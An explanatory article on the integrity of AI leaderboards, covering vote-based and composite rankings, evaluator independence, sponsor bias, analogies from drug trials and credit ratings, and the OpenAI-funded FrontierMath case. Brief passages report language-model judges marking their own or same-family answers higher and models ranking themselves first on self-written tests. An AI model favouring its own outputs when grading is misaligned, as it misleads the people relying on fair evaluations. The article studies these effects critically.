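# Leaderboard integrity: sponsor bias, selective model inclusion and the independence of AI evaluation sites

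## How AI leaderboards work and who runs them

An AI leaderboard is a public ranking of artificial intelligence models. Most are large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, though separate leaderboards rank models that make images or video. Some leaderboards rank models by users' votes and others by benchmarks. A benchmark measures what a model can do, using a fixed set of tasks and a scoring rule. The scoring rule can affect a model's score as much as the tasks do. GPQA Diamond consists of 198 hard science questions with four possible answers each. Epoch AI, a research nonprofit that runs the test on many models, gives no points for an answer in the wrong format. Under this rule, the model Yi-34B-Chat averaged 15% over 16 runs, below the 25% expected from random guessing.

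A leaderboard's operator is the organisation that runs it and sets its rules, and a model's developer is the company or group that made it. Anyone can download an open-weight model's trained parameters and run the model on their own machines, whereas a proprietary model is available only through its developer's service or a licensed host. Operators usually reach proprietary models through an API (application programming interface), which lets one program send requests to another and receive answers. They are therefore testing whatever the developer or host is serving through the API at the time.

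Developers advertise their benchmark results. OpenAI's launch page for its 2026 model GPT-6 Astra opens with scores of 98% on the fourth tier of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, another well-known test. VentureBeat describes the rankings published by the company Artificial Analysis as "closely watched by developers and enterprise buyers". First place changes hands quickly. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-4 topped it for roughly a year after March 2023, and the longest lead since then lasted a little over three months.

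### Rankings built from votes

The best-known voting site is Arena, which opened in 2023. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, launched it as Chatbot Arena (Contrary Research). It later became a company called LMArena, then shortened its name to Arena. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes the procedure. A user types a question, two anonymous models answer it, and the user votes for the better answer. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote, so that brands cannot influence it. By 22 November 2026, Arena had collected 9,241,799 votes on 427 models for its main text leaderboard (Arena, 2026).

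The simplest way to turn votes into a ranking would be to count how often each model wins. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, explain the trouble with this: a model that happened to meet weak opponents would look strong. Arena instead uses the Bradley-Terry model, a method that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives every competitor a single number for strength. If model A has strength a and model B has strength b, then

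P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(a − b)))

The formula depends only on the difference between the two models' strengths. Equally strong models each win half the time, and the stronger model's chance of winning approaches 100% as the gap widens. Arena estimates the strengths using logistic regression, which finds the values that make the recorded votes most probable. It then rescales these values and adds 1,000 to produce the Arena score, which puts the scores in the range of chess ratings without changing the predicted win probabilities. On the chess scale, a model that leads by d points wins with probability 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)), so a difference of 1 in the strengths of the first formula equals about 174 points.

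If A beats B in 60 of 100 votes, the formula puts A about 70 points above B. If B beats C equally often, C is another 70 points lower, and the method predicts that A would beat C about 69% of the time, even if the two have never been compared. The method is attractive because it can rank models without comparing every pair. According to Singh and colleagues, it assumes that strength carries over from one pairing to the next, that a chain of contests connects every model to every other, and that the recorded contests are a fair sample.

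The top models' scores differed little on 22 November. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led with 1,527 points, followed by Gemini 4 Argon, also from Google, with 1,520. With a seven-point lead, a model would win 51.0% of contests that have a clear winner. Meta's Muse Spark 1.2, in fifteenth place with 1,493 points, would still win about 45% of such contests against the leader.

Every score is also an estimate from a limited number of votes, so Arena publishes a 95% confidence interval around it, a range that should contain the true value 95 times in 100 if the statistical model's assumptions hold. Arena requires at least 1,000 votes before it lists a model. A rough calculation suggests that this many votes would give an interval of about 20 points either way for a model that meets evenly matched opponents of known strength, and that narrowing the interval to four points either way would take around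 29,000 votes. Even identical models can therefore receive different scores. In March 2025, Singh and colleagues, most of whom worked at Cohere, whose models Arena ranks, submitted two identical copies of one Cohere model without telling Arena they were the same. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, each with an interval of about 20 points either way, and four other models sat between them on the leaderboard.

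Arena shows the uncertainty in its rankings by printing a "rank spread" beside each model's rank. The best rank a model could hold is one plus the number of models whose whole interval lies above its own. The worst is found similarly, by counting the models whose whole interval lies below. Two models are tied if their spreads overlap. If the two leading Gemini models had intervals of only plus or minus four points, they would be tied for first place. Headlines that name the leader usually omit the spread.

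### Rankings built from test scores

The other common design is the composite index, which averages a model's results on several benchmarks. The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index is a prominent example. Version 5.0, introduced in late October 2026, combines nine tests in four equally weighted categories. The weights below come from Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*. "Private" means the operator or the test's maker withholds the tasks or answers so that developers cannot train their models on them.

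| Category (25% each) | Test | What the model has to do | Weight | Private |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge work | AA-Briefcase v1.1 | Complete long office projects | 15% | Yes |
| | AutomationBench-AA | Carry out workflows across business software | 5% | Yes |
| | GDP.pdf | Answer questions on long professional documents | 5% | No |
| Coding | FrontierCode 2.0 | Change code in real open-source projects | 15% | Yes |
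| | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Do technical work through a command line | 10% | No |
| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1 | Carry out research tasks through a command line | 15% | No |
| | CritPt v2, hard subset | Solve research-level physics problems | 10% | Yes |
| General | AA-Omniscience v1.1 | Recall facts without inventing them | 15% | Yes |
| | HLE-Diamond | Answer expert questions from many academic fields | 10% | No |

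Although the categories are weighted equally, the individual tests are not, and AA-Briefcase counts three times as much as GDP.pdf. Artificial Analysis built AA-Briefcase and AA-Omniscience, which together account for 30% of the total. Artificial Analysis' *AI Model Evaluations* lists outside companies as the makers of several other tests, including Zapier (AutomationBench), Surge AI (GDP.pdf) and Cognition (FrontierCode). The suite is mainly English text, so strength in other languages does little to raise a model's score.

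The arithmetic is a weighted average once every result is on a common scale. Most tests already yield a percentage. AA-Briefcase yields a rating derived partly from pairwise comparisons, and Raschka (2026), who keeps a public gallery of model designs, gives the conversion: subtract 500, divide by 2,000, and cut off anything below 0 or above 1. A rating of 1,500 thus becomes 0.5 and adds 7.5 points to the index. Raschka also calculates category scores. In early November 2026 the model Mistral Large 4 had 40.6 for knowledge work, 18.9 for coding, 13.0 for science and 31.7 for general ability. The plain average is 26.05, and the official total was 26.0. (The two can drift apart, because Artificial Analysis freezes the AA-Briefcase rating that goes into the total.)

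Changing the category weights changes the overall score, even when the test results stay the same. If science counted for 40% and each remaining category for 20%, Mistral Large 4's score would fall to 23.4. If knowledge work counted for 40% instead, it would rise to 29.0. No fact about the model can show which score is right, because the weights reflect the operator's judgement about what buyers and researchers should care about.

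Changing the tests has the same effect. On 1 September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) scored Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 66 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 61. Two revisions followed within days, after which the same models scored 53 and 47, mostly because the tests had become harder. The order at the top also changed. After the first revision, on 4 September, Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked Claude Fable 5.1 first and the new GPT-6 Astra second. The second revision swapped in two tests, Terminal-Bench 4.0 and AutomationBench-AA. GPT-6 Astra did best on both and tied Claude Fable 5.1 at 53.

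Artificial Analysis said it was bringing forward changes planned for version 5 so that the index would include harder, more realistic work and more private material. Those are good reasons, and the private share of the index did grow, from 20% before the revisions to 60% in version 5.0. But a reader who saw only the two rankings might have concluded that OpenAI's model had improved within the week.

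### Who runs the leaderboards

Five kinds of organisation rank or compare AI models, and they live on different money.

| Kind of operator | Example | Main source of income |
|---|---|---|
| Venture-backed company | Arena | Investors' capital, and fees from customers that include AI developers |
| Research nonprofit | Epoch AI | Philanthropic grants and donations |
| University group | MathArena, at ETH Zurich | University funds and research grants |
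| Government institute | UK AI Security Institute | Public money |
| AI developer | Google, through its data-science site Kaggle | Google's own business, chiefly advertising |

The types of organization that run AI evaluations overlap. Arena began as an academic project, but its *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) now explains changes of method to "the community and our customers". Epoch AI relies mainly on philanthropy but also accepts dedicated grants and commissioned work for certain benchmarks. Government institutes mostly publish reports on particular models and keep no standing leaderboard, but other evaluators use their tools. Epoch AI, for example, runs its own tests on Inspect, software that the UK institute built.

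A developer that runs a leaderboard may end up ranking its own models. In a 2026 newsletter listing the leaders of many benchmarks, Doroshenko reported that Google's Gemini Deep Research Agent ranked first among thirteen models on Kaggle's DeepSearchQA, a test of online research. The agent may well have been the best of them, but readers cannot be sure of that from the rank alone, because Google also ran the leaderboard.

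### The operator's choices

The operator of a leaderboard makes six decisions before a ranking appears, roughly in this order: who will fund it, which tasks to set, which models to test, how to configure them, how to combine the scores, and what to publish. Any of these decisions can tilt the ranking in someone's favour, whether or not the operator intends it.

An operator's budget limits which tests it can run. Epoch AI began with GPQA Diamond and a set of competition mathematics problems because they were convenient to run, popular with researchers and not yet saturated. A benchmark is saturated when the best models score too close to the maximum for it to separate them. Epoch AI republishes other people's results for tests that would be too expensive to run itself, and it warns that it knows less about how those results were produced.

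No operator tests every model. Epoch AI gives priority to leading releases from the main AI companies, and is also interested in the best downloadable models and in models from outside the United States. Under the rules in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, a model can appear on the leaderboard only if it is generally available to the public or about to be, and Arena may retire it later.

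The test configuration includes the prompt, the tools the model may use, how much reasoning effort it may spend, the number of attempts it gets and the service that runs it. Epoch AI, for example, leaves each model's randomness setting at the developer's default and gives the model no standing instructions. Some cases have no obvious default. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, declined certain requests for safety reasons, and an evaluator could either count the refusal as a failure or let an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answer instead. Artificial Analysis allowed the substitute. According to *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, the older model answered roughly 8% of the tasks in the index, most of them in science. The published score therefore combines the results of two models, and it reflects what a customer would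 get better than what Claude Fable 5 can do alone.

To combine scores, a site chooses weights for an index or a statistical model for votes. Sites differ most in the last step, publication. Epoch AI publishes the full record of most of its own runs, including each answer and its mark, though for FrontierMath it shows only ten public questions. Arena publishes its ranking code and a fraction of its votes, and it sends the results of tests on unreleased models privately to their developers. Artificial Analysis publishes its weights and methods in detail, but 60% of its index now comes from tests with private tasks or answers. Keeping that material private stops developers from training on it, but it means outsiders can't repeat the tests in full.

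## What independence, conflict of interest and bias mean

An operator is independent of a developer when the developer cannot reward or punish it for a result. Few operators fully meet that standard, because they need money, staff and models to test, and AI companies can supply all three. Independence therefore comes in degrees, and an operator can be independent in one respect, such as funding, but not in another, such as access to models.

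### Four kinds of independence

Financial independence means that no developer's payments or shareholdings matter much to the operator or its staff. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues propose outside safety audits of AI companies in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), and much of what they write about auditors also applies to leaderboards. They note that in other industries, a client usually counts as a threat to an auditor's independence once it supplies 10% or 15% of the auditor's yearly fees. They suspect that AI may need a higher threshold because there are few leading developers to work for. They also want fees that don't depend on the result, but don't think this is enough, since an auditor on a flat fee may still believe that a favorable report will bring in the next job.

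Organisational independence depends on who controls the operator. A developer that ranks its own models has none, however careful its staff are, and Brundage and colleagues don't count a company's internal audit team as independent either. However, some of the people consulted for NTIA's *Ecosystem Requirements* (2024), part of a US government report on AI accountability, warned that an auditor can satisfy every legal definition of independence and still be "captured" by those who pay for its services.

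An evaluator has editorial independence if it decides what to publish. An evaluator that runs its tests freely still lacks this independence if a contract lets the developer delay, trim or veto the report. According to Brundage and colleagues, when outside evaluators work with confidential information, developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the work, usually under contracts that are not public.

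Independence of access means that the evaluator can work without the developer's cooperation. Anyone can test an open-weight model without permission, but an evaluator needs the developer's invitation to test a model before release. Because the next invitation depends on good relations, evaluators may feel pressure to soften their findings. Financial records don't show this pressure, and even a nonprofit that takes no money from AI companies can face it. But an evaluator that refuses all cooperation may miss things that deeper access would reveal.

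### Conflict of interest, bias, random error and fraud

A conflict of interest is an arrangement that gives an evaluator a reason to favour someone, whether or not the evaluator does so. A contract or a share register is enough to prove that one exists. Results are biased when they consistently lean in one direction. Sponsor bias is a systematic shift in results, or in their presentation, in favour of whoever pays. Conflicts of interest and bias can each occur without the other, so even a serious conflict does not prove that an operator's results are biased.

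Random error has no consistent direction. Only luck separated the Arena scores of Cohere's two identical models. For any two models on a leaderboard,

measured lead = true lead + bias + random error

More votes or test runs reduce random error but not bias. An operator can also turn random error into bias by repeating runs selectively. Suppose two models are equally good, so each comes out ahead in half of all test runs. If the sponsor's model wins the first run, the operator publishes that result. If it loses, the operator suspects a glitch, runs the test again and publishes the second result. Even though every run was conducted honestly, the sponsor's model leads in 75% of published results (50% from first runs, plus half of the remaining 50%).

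Large score differences can also arise when no one has a stake in the result. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of LLaMA 65B, which received scores of 63.7 and 48.8 on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, from evaluators using different testing software. If a paid operator had published the higher score and an unpaid one the lower, the 15-point gap would have looked like corruption.

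Unlike fraud, such as inventing a score, bias doesn't require an intention to deceive. *One prompt is not enough* (2026) examined embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers so that software can compare meanings. It compared each model's reported score on a standard benchmark with the scores the same model got using a range of plausible prompts. Most models' reported scores were above the median of that range. The paper calls the practice "prompt hacking" but notes that a developer may have reported the prompt that worked best during development, which broke no rule. A rule that fixed the prompt in advance would address this kind of bias, but punishing deception would not.

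### The name-swap test

A simple test for bias is whether the operator would have made the same decision if the two developers' names had been swapped and everything else, including the models' answers, had stayed the same. The operator that reran the evaluation only when its sponsor lost clearly fails. It is harder to tell whether Artificial Analysis passes. It let an older Anthropic model answer when Claude Fable 5 refused a question, and it passes only if it would have done the same for an OpenAI or Google model that refused as often. A written rule for all developers, adopted before the results came in, would be good evidence that it would have.

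Arena hides models' names from people while they vote, which protects the vote from bias toward a company. It doesn't protect decisions made by Arena's staff, who know which company made each model.

An operator can apply a rule equally to every model and still have chosen it to favor one company. For example, an index might give science 40% of the total score for every model. Checking for favoritism means asking whether the operator would still have chosen 40% if a competitor's model had been the stronger one in science.

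Many benchmarks use a language model to mark the answers. *Play Favorites* (2025) found that such judges tend to give higher marks to their own answers and to those of models from the same family, even after accounting for some judges being more generous to everyone. Swapping names wouldn't detect this bias either, because a judge can have it without being told who wrote each answer, so the operator would have to swap the judge instead. The effect can be small. In *OPOR-Bench* (2025), where models wrote and marked reports on public opinion, DeepSeek-V3 marked its own reports up by 0.03 points and GPT-4o marked its own down by 0.02, in each case less than 1% of the rating scale.

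For a single decision, the name-swap test is usually a thought experiment, because nobody sees what the operator would have done if the name had been different. With a long record of similar decisions, researchers can measure whether the name made a difference.

### Hard cases

An operator that charges every company it ranks the same fee has no financial reason to prefer one customer to another. It may still prefer customers to a university group that can't pay, and it has a reason to keep its customers happy as a group. Each customer also has some leverage, because one of ten equal customers supplies 10% of the income and can leave. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that the leading companies pool their money in a common fund. This would weaken the link between a particular payer and a particular result, though the evaluators would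 still depend on the companies' willingness to keep paying. Brundage and colleagues mention an industry-wide levy as another option. If it were compulsory, no company could threaten to stop paying.

A sponsor that never sees the questions can't inflate its score in the most direct way, by training its model on them. But secrecy protects only weakly against favouritism. The sponsor may have had a say in the subject of the test, and the operator still knows who is paying when it decides which models to include, how to configure them and what to publish.

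A developer that publishes a benchmark on which its own model leads, as Google did with DeepSearchQA, has an obvious conflict of interest. At a 2024 workshop, Rumman Chowdhury, then head of the nonprofit Humane Intelligence, objected to companies that "write their own tests and they grade themselves", according to Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024). The model's lead may still be real. A developer that cares about online research will train its models to do it and also build tests of it, so the results favour its models without any cheating. Language models showed a similar bias in *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves* (2025), where they wrote and graded translation tests and each tended to rank itself first, out of line with the other models' consensus. It is useful to ask whether a developer would have published its benchmark if a rival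 had come top. A history of publishing such results is good evidence that it would have.

A rival developer that audits a leaderboard has the opposite conflict of interest, because it may gain if the ranking looks unreliable. Cohere's researchers were in this position when they studied Arena. Readers have reason to check such an audit closely, but the conflict alone doesn't make its findings wrong. Another developer could easily check some of them by submitting two identical models to Arena and seeing whether their scores differ, and its own interest in the outcome would hardly matter.

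Nonprofits can have financial conflicts too. A nonprofit might keep $10 million in a stock-market index fund that has 5% of its money in a company that develops AI. If a flattering ranking raised that company's share price by 1%, the nonprofit would gain $5,000. If it had put the whole $10 million into the company, it would gain $100,000. Brundage and colleagues make a similar distinction, saying that lead auditors should own no shares directly in the company they audit and should disclose any indirect holdings. The index fund still gives the nonprofit a stake in the AI industry as a whole, which matters little when it ranks two companies but more when it reports on how fast AI is improving.

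### What medicine found

Medicine has decades of evidence on whether a study's funding affects its results. Most clinical trial reports name the funder, so researchers can compare results by who paid. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review by Lundh and colleagues for Cochrane, an organisation that compiles medical evidence, combined 75 papers that made such comparisons. Those papers covered more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*.

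Studies sponsored by the manufacturer found the product effective 1.27 times as often as other studies did (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37). At that ratio, if 50 of every 100 other studies found a product effective, about 64 of every 100 sponsored studies would too. Sponsored studies also reached favourable overall conclusions 1.34 times as often (1.19 to 1.51). The reviewers rated the quality of the evidence as moderate for effectiveness and low for conclusions.

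The sponsored studies did about as well as the others on most standard checks of method, including how researchers assigned patients to treatments, and did better at blinding (hiding who received which treatment). But their conclusions agreed with their results only 0.83 times as often as those of other studies. This is a reason not to treat a leaderboard's careful methods page as proof of neutrality.

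The review leaves open how much of the difference funding caused. Companies may sponsor trials of drugs they already have good reason to think will work, or they may choose weak treatments for comparison. *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise* cites a 2006 overview in which most industry-funded trials compared the company's drug with a placebo, another of the company's drugs or a different dose of the same drug.

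Oostrom (2024), in *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy*, avoided this problem by comparing trials that tested the same drugs against each other but had different funders, which is close to a name-swap test. The antidepressant Effexor did better than Prozac in twelve of the fourteen trials funded only by Effexor's maker, Wyeth, but in only one of the three trials with other funding. Three trials are very few, but the pattern held across a large set of trials of antidepressants and antipsychotics. A drug appeared 49% more effective (0.17 standard deviations, on a base of 0.35) when its maker or marketer was involved than when the same drug faced the same competitors without that involvement.

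Oostrom found that selective publication explained most of the gap. Trials that made the sponsor's drug look good were more likely to be published, and the gap shrank once Oostrom added unpublished trials. It was also smaller after 2005, when leading medical journals began to require researchers to register their trials in advance. The dose, the length of the trial and the patients' characteristics didn't explain the gap.

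The parallel with AI is closest on selection, because developers and operators also choose which rivals to include and which results to release. The comparison is looser in other ways. Outsiders can repeat many benchmarks in days, whereas a late-stage drug trial costs $35 million on average, so a misleading AI result ought to be easier to expose. But a developer can train a model on the test questions, which has no equivalent in a drug trial. A company can also change the model behind an API and keep the name, whereas Effexor is the same molecule in every trial.

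### What credit ratings found

Credit-rating agencies grade bonds by how likely the borrower is to repay. Moody's began charging the companies that issue bonds in 1970, while its competitor Standard & Poor's (S&P) went on charging investors until July 1974. Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2011), in *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?*, used those four years as a natural experiment. They compared the two agencies' ratings of the same corporate bonds, issued between 1971 and 1978, so that a general change in the bond market would affect both sets of ratings.

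While only Moody's charged issuers, its ratings were higher than S&P's. After S&P began charging them too, its ratings rose until the difference disappeared. The average increase was about 20% of a rating category, which cut the interest rate on a bond by roughly 0.1 percentage points and saved the issuer $51,000 a year in 1974 dollars. Jiang and colleagues found the increase only among bonds with higher expected fees, where S&P had more to gain from pleasing the issuer, or lower credit quality, where the issuer had more need of a better grade.

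This looks like sponsor bias, but some of the generosity may have reflected better information, since companies that pay an agency may tell it more. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) studied the same period and found that agencies paid by issuers became relatively more accurate and timely at predicting default. Their more optimistic ratings also predicted higher future profits. The same ambiguity affects AI rankings. A developer that works closely with an operator may get a higher score because the operator has become lenient, or because it has learned to run the model properly. Of the two, only leniency should make the score a worse guide to how the model performs elsewhere.

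Charging readers instead of the companies under review doesn't necessarily remove the conflict of interest. *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) reports that participants who rated companies on behalf of investors leaned towards the client's position, though less so when the company had sophisticated investors. An AI leaderboard funded by subscriptions from investment funds could be biased in a similar way, because a fund that owns shares in a developer wants that developer to do well.

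Rating agencies resemble leaderboards more closely than drug trials do, because a few well-known organizations repeatedly grade a whole market. But a bond eventually pays or defaults, so researchers can check its rating against the outcome, whereas no later event shows whether a model deserved 53 points or 47. Moody's and S&P also rated the same bonds on comparable scales, while AI leaderboards mostly use different tests. Most benchmark scores come from a fixed marking rule, so a leaderboard operator has less room to be generous in the marking itself and more in the decisions around it.

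### The evidence in AI evaluation

No study of AI leaderboards appears to have compared scores for the same model from evaluators its developer pays and evaluators its developer doesn't pay, as Oostrom did for drugs. The finding that developers report better-than-typical scores for most embedding models shows a tilt in one direction, but it concerns the results developers report, not payments to a leaderboard operator.

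Part of the difficulty is that few models have scores from more than one source on the same benchmark. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) collected about 102,000 published results. Of 49,865 pairings of a model with a benchmark, 98.2% had a score from only one source. Developers' own technical reports add little outside evidence. *The novelty exposed* (2026) examined 40 reports on open-weight models and found that only eight included any third-party evaluation. In 22 of the reports, some or all of the rival models' scores came from other reports. In eight, the developers reran the rival models under one setup.

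Where several organisations reported the same measurement, Reuel and colleagues found that their scores differed by more than 5% in 94 of 181 cases. These differences could favour the developer or go against it, and some may be random error, because the 5% threshold makes no allowance for chance. Scores can also differ without a developer's involvement. For OpenAI's GPT-5 on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, the website LLM Stats listed 84.7% and Artificial Analysis listed 98.9%.

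The same collection contains 180 pairings of a developer's score with an outsider's, enough for a first test of whether developers' scores tend to be higher. If neither side's scores tended to be higher, the developer's would be ahead in about 90 pairings, and chance alone would seldom push the number above 103. This assumes the pairings are independent, which is generous because one company's habits could affect many of them. A much higher count would show that developers tend to report better scores for their own models than outsiders do, but the reason would be hard to determine. In these pairings, the developers' reports recorded none of the basic settings needed to repeat a run, and the outsiders' reports recorded 16.6% of them on average, so a reader could seldom tell whether a higher score came from a flattering setup or a competent one.

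## Benchmarks paid for by an AI developer

A developer can pay for the test itself. The best-documented case is FrontierMath, a set of unpublished mathematics problems that Epoch AI built with OpenAI's money. The problems range from undergraduate to research level. A program marks the answers, which are typically large integers or complicated expressions that a model is very unlikely to guess.

### The contract and the announcement

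The investor Nat Friedman paid for a pilot. Epoch AI then approached several possible funders and reached an agreement with OpenAI, whose terms appear in Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. OpenAI commissioned 300 problems and owned them. It received the problems and their solutions, except that it would get only the questions for a planned holdout set of 50. A holdout set is a set of test problems whose answers, and sometimes questions, are withheld from every developer. Epoch AI could test any company's models and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to show the problems to anyone else, and it also needed permission to name OpenAI publicly as the sponsor.

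Epoch AI announced the benchmark in November 2024. The best models then solved fewer than 2% of the problems, as Scientific American later reported. Before the announcement, Epoch AI had asked for permission to disclose OpenAI's role, but it received permission only shortly before OpenAI unveiled its o3 model on 20 December. OpenAI said o3 had solved 25.2% of the problems, compared with a previous best of 2.0%. On the same day, Epoch AI added a sentence to its paper thanking OpenAI for its "support in creating the benchmark", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*.

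That sentence didn't reveal that OpenAI owned the problems and had most of the answers. Fortune (2025) reported that the wider arrangement drew attention only in January 2025, after an Epoch AI contractor complained on the forum LessWrong that contributors had not known who was paying. It also emerged that OpenAI had run the o3 test itself, on its own copy of the problems. Elliot Glazer, Epoch AI's lead mathematician, believed the score was accurate but said Epoch AI "can't vouch for it until we independently evaluate the model".

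Critics made four complaints, often together, and the evidence for them varies a great deal. They said that OpenAI might have trained o3 on the problems, that it might have used them to choose among versions of the model, that it had controlled when the public learned of its role, and that Epoch AI had misled the mathematicians who wrote the problems.

### Training on the problems

A model trained on a test can reproduce answers it could not have worked out. No public evidence shows that OpenAI trained a model on FrontierMath. Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch AI's associate director, said OpenAI had verbally agreed not to. Nat McAleese, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote that the company had not trained on FrontierMath or anything derived from it, and had downloaded the problems long after the training data was frozen.

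Outsiders can't check either statement because OpenAI doesn't publish its training data. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* gave the company a zero on disclosing its main sources of licensed data. A company could also break a promise like this by accident if a copy of the problems got into a training set.

The holdout offered a better check, because a model that has memorised solutions should do better on problems whose solutions its developer has than on the rest. The economist Paul Romer argued in *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech* that this check was worthless, because OpenAI would have the holdout questions and could pay other mathematicians to solve them. OpenAI could do that, but it would take deliberate cheating, and the holdout could still expose an accidental leak of the answer key.

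Its size was a more ordinary weakness. For a model that solves a quarter of all such problems, the standard error of the difference between 250 shared problems and 50 held-out ones is

√(0.25 × 0.75 × (1/250 + 1/50)) ≈ 6.7 percentage points

A gap of up to 13 points could therefore easily be luck. The holdout could reveal wholesale memorisation but not a modest advantage.

Epoch AI later built a stronger holdout into Tier 4, an extra set of 50 research-level problems, two of them public. OpenAI has 28 of the 48 private problems and their solutions, but can't see the other 20. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro solved eight of the 48 in at least one of two runs, and five of those eight were hidden from OpenAI. The model solved 25% of the hidden problems and 11% of the shared ones, the opposite of what memorisation would produce. Eight successes are too few to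 rule out a small advantage, and the hidden problems may have been easier. The result also concerns a later model than o3.

### Choosing among versions of a model

A company produces many versions of a model during development, and if it has a good test, it can run them all and keep whichever does best. A promise not to train on the problems doesn't forbid this, because no version learns from the answers. McAleese denied that OpenAI did this with o3, saying that it looked at the FrontierMath results only after it had picked the version to announce. Again, outsiders have only the company's word, and the denial covered o3 and its predecessor o1, not later models.

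Choosing the best-scoring version this way raises the score partly through luck. Suppose ten versions could each solve 20% of such problems in the long run. On a test of 180 problems, each score has a standard error of about three points, so the best of the ten would average about 25% if the scores varied independently. The effect would be smaller if the versions came from one model, because they tend to fail on the same problems. Luck could add a few points to a score, but it couldn't raise one from 2% to 25%. The added points would be hard to detect with a 50-problem holdout, where a score of 20% has a standard error of almost six points.

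Access to a benchmark can also help a sponsor actually improve its models, because it can use hard problems with reliable answers to find out which training methods work. One commenter on *Some lessons from the OpenAI FrontierMath debacle* suggested that OpenAI could have used FrontierMath to check a second model that grades steps of reasoning, which could have helped o3 a lot. A model improved in this way would be better at mathematics and would also do better on the holdout, so comparing its scores on the two sets of problems would not reveal the sponsor's advantage. The score would be accurate, but the sponsor would have had a development tool that its rivals lacked. The same commenter conceded that OpenAI could have hired mathematicians to write similar problems without much delay. If so, the access gave OpenAI little advantage, though a smaller developer might have found it harder to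 replace.

### Control over publicity

The contract is the evidence that OpenAI controlled when its sponsorship was disclosed. For about six weeks, people discussed FrontierMath without knowing that OpenAI, whose models it would rank, had paid for it. They learned of the sponsorship on the day OpenAI announced its record score, so whatever the reason for the delay, they could not question the arrangement before the score made headlines.

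Exclusive access gave OpenAI a second advantage. It could test o3 privately, with its own software and as much computing power as it liked, and have a score ready for launch day. A rival had to rely on Epoch AI to run the test, because Epoch AI couldn't hand over the problems without OpenAI's written permission. The arrangement fails the name-swap test, because if Google had made o3 and OpenAI had made Gemini, Google could not have announced its score in the same way. The no-training promise and the holdout would not have removed this advantage even if both had worked perfectly.

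### Misleading the contributors

More than 60 mathematicians wrote problems for FrontierMath, which OpenAI sponsored. They had signed agreements to keep the problems secret, and many believed that only Epoch AI would use them. Epoch AI admits that many contributors didn't know about the sponsorship. Its contract barred it from naming OpenAI, but it could have told them that an AI company was paying.

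Jaime Sevilla, Epoch AI's director, later wrote in *What is Epoch?* (2025) that Epoch AI had disclosed OpenAI's funding only to contributors who explicitly asked. Besiroglu had said in January that Epoch AI told some mathematicians about funding from an AI lab without naming the lab. It is unclear from the two accounts how much even the contributors who asked were told.

This is the best supported of the four complaints, and it doesn't depend on whether any score was accurate. Some of the mathematicians might have refused to work for OpenAI, or asked for more money. A holdout set could not have protected them, and once they had handed over their problems, an apology came too late for them to refuse or negotiate.

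### Epoch AI's test of the released o3

Romer had predicted that OpenAI would never let Epoch AI assess o3 independently. On 18 April 2025, days after OpenAI released the model, Epoch AI published a score of about 10% for it (Crouse, 2025, *OpenAI's o3*). Publishing a score less than half its sponsor's is good evidence that Epoch AI kept its editorial independence. The gap between the scores is much weaker evidence that OpenAI had cheated in December, because so much else had changed by April.

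OpenAI confirmed to the ARC Prize Foundation, the nonprofit behind the ARC-AGI tests, that the released o3 was a different model from the December version, which the foundation had also tested. OpenAI had since tuned o3 for chat and other products, and the released model had less computing power available for each answer, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025). At the December launch, OpenAI's Mark Chen had attributed the score of over 25%, the one readers remembered, to "aggressive test-time compute settings". The results OpenAI published that month also included a lower score that matched what Epoch AI later found, as Business Ghana's *OpenAI’s o3 AI model scores lower* noted.

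Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* adds two more possible reasons. OpenAI may have used a more powerful scaffold, the software around a model that lets it run code and use other tools. The problem sets also differed, since OpenAI's results came from a set of 180 problems and Epoch AI's from a later set of 290. That difference can't explain the whole gap. A score of 25.2% on 180 problems means about 45 correct answers. If the 290 problems included the original 180, and the December version had got those 45 right but failed all 110 new ones, it would still have scored 15.5%.

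The ARC-AGI-1 results suggest that the April score was lower because of differences in the model and its computing budget. On a test set that ARC Prize controlled, the December version scored 76%, or 88% with more computing power, while the released o3 scored 53% at its medium setting. A similar drop on a test that OpenAI didn't own suggests that the released model was weaker. But the comparison is imperfect, because OpenAI said it had included 75% of the ARC-AGI-1 dataset in the December version's training and had not trained the released model on it directly. The April test did not confirm the 25.2% score, because the model that earned that score was not the one available to customers.

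### What changed afterwards

In June 2025 Sevilla acknowledged that OpenAI's exclusive access had "diminished confidence in FrontierMath results for OpenAI models". Epoch AI promised to keep ownership of future benchmarks, offer AI companies equitable access, and name the funders before releasing a benchmark. FrontierMath stayed under the old terms, and OpenAI still has exclusive access to part of it.

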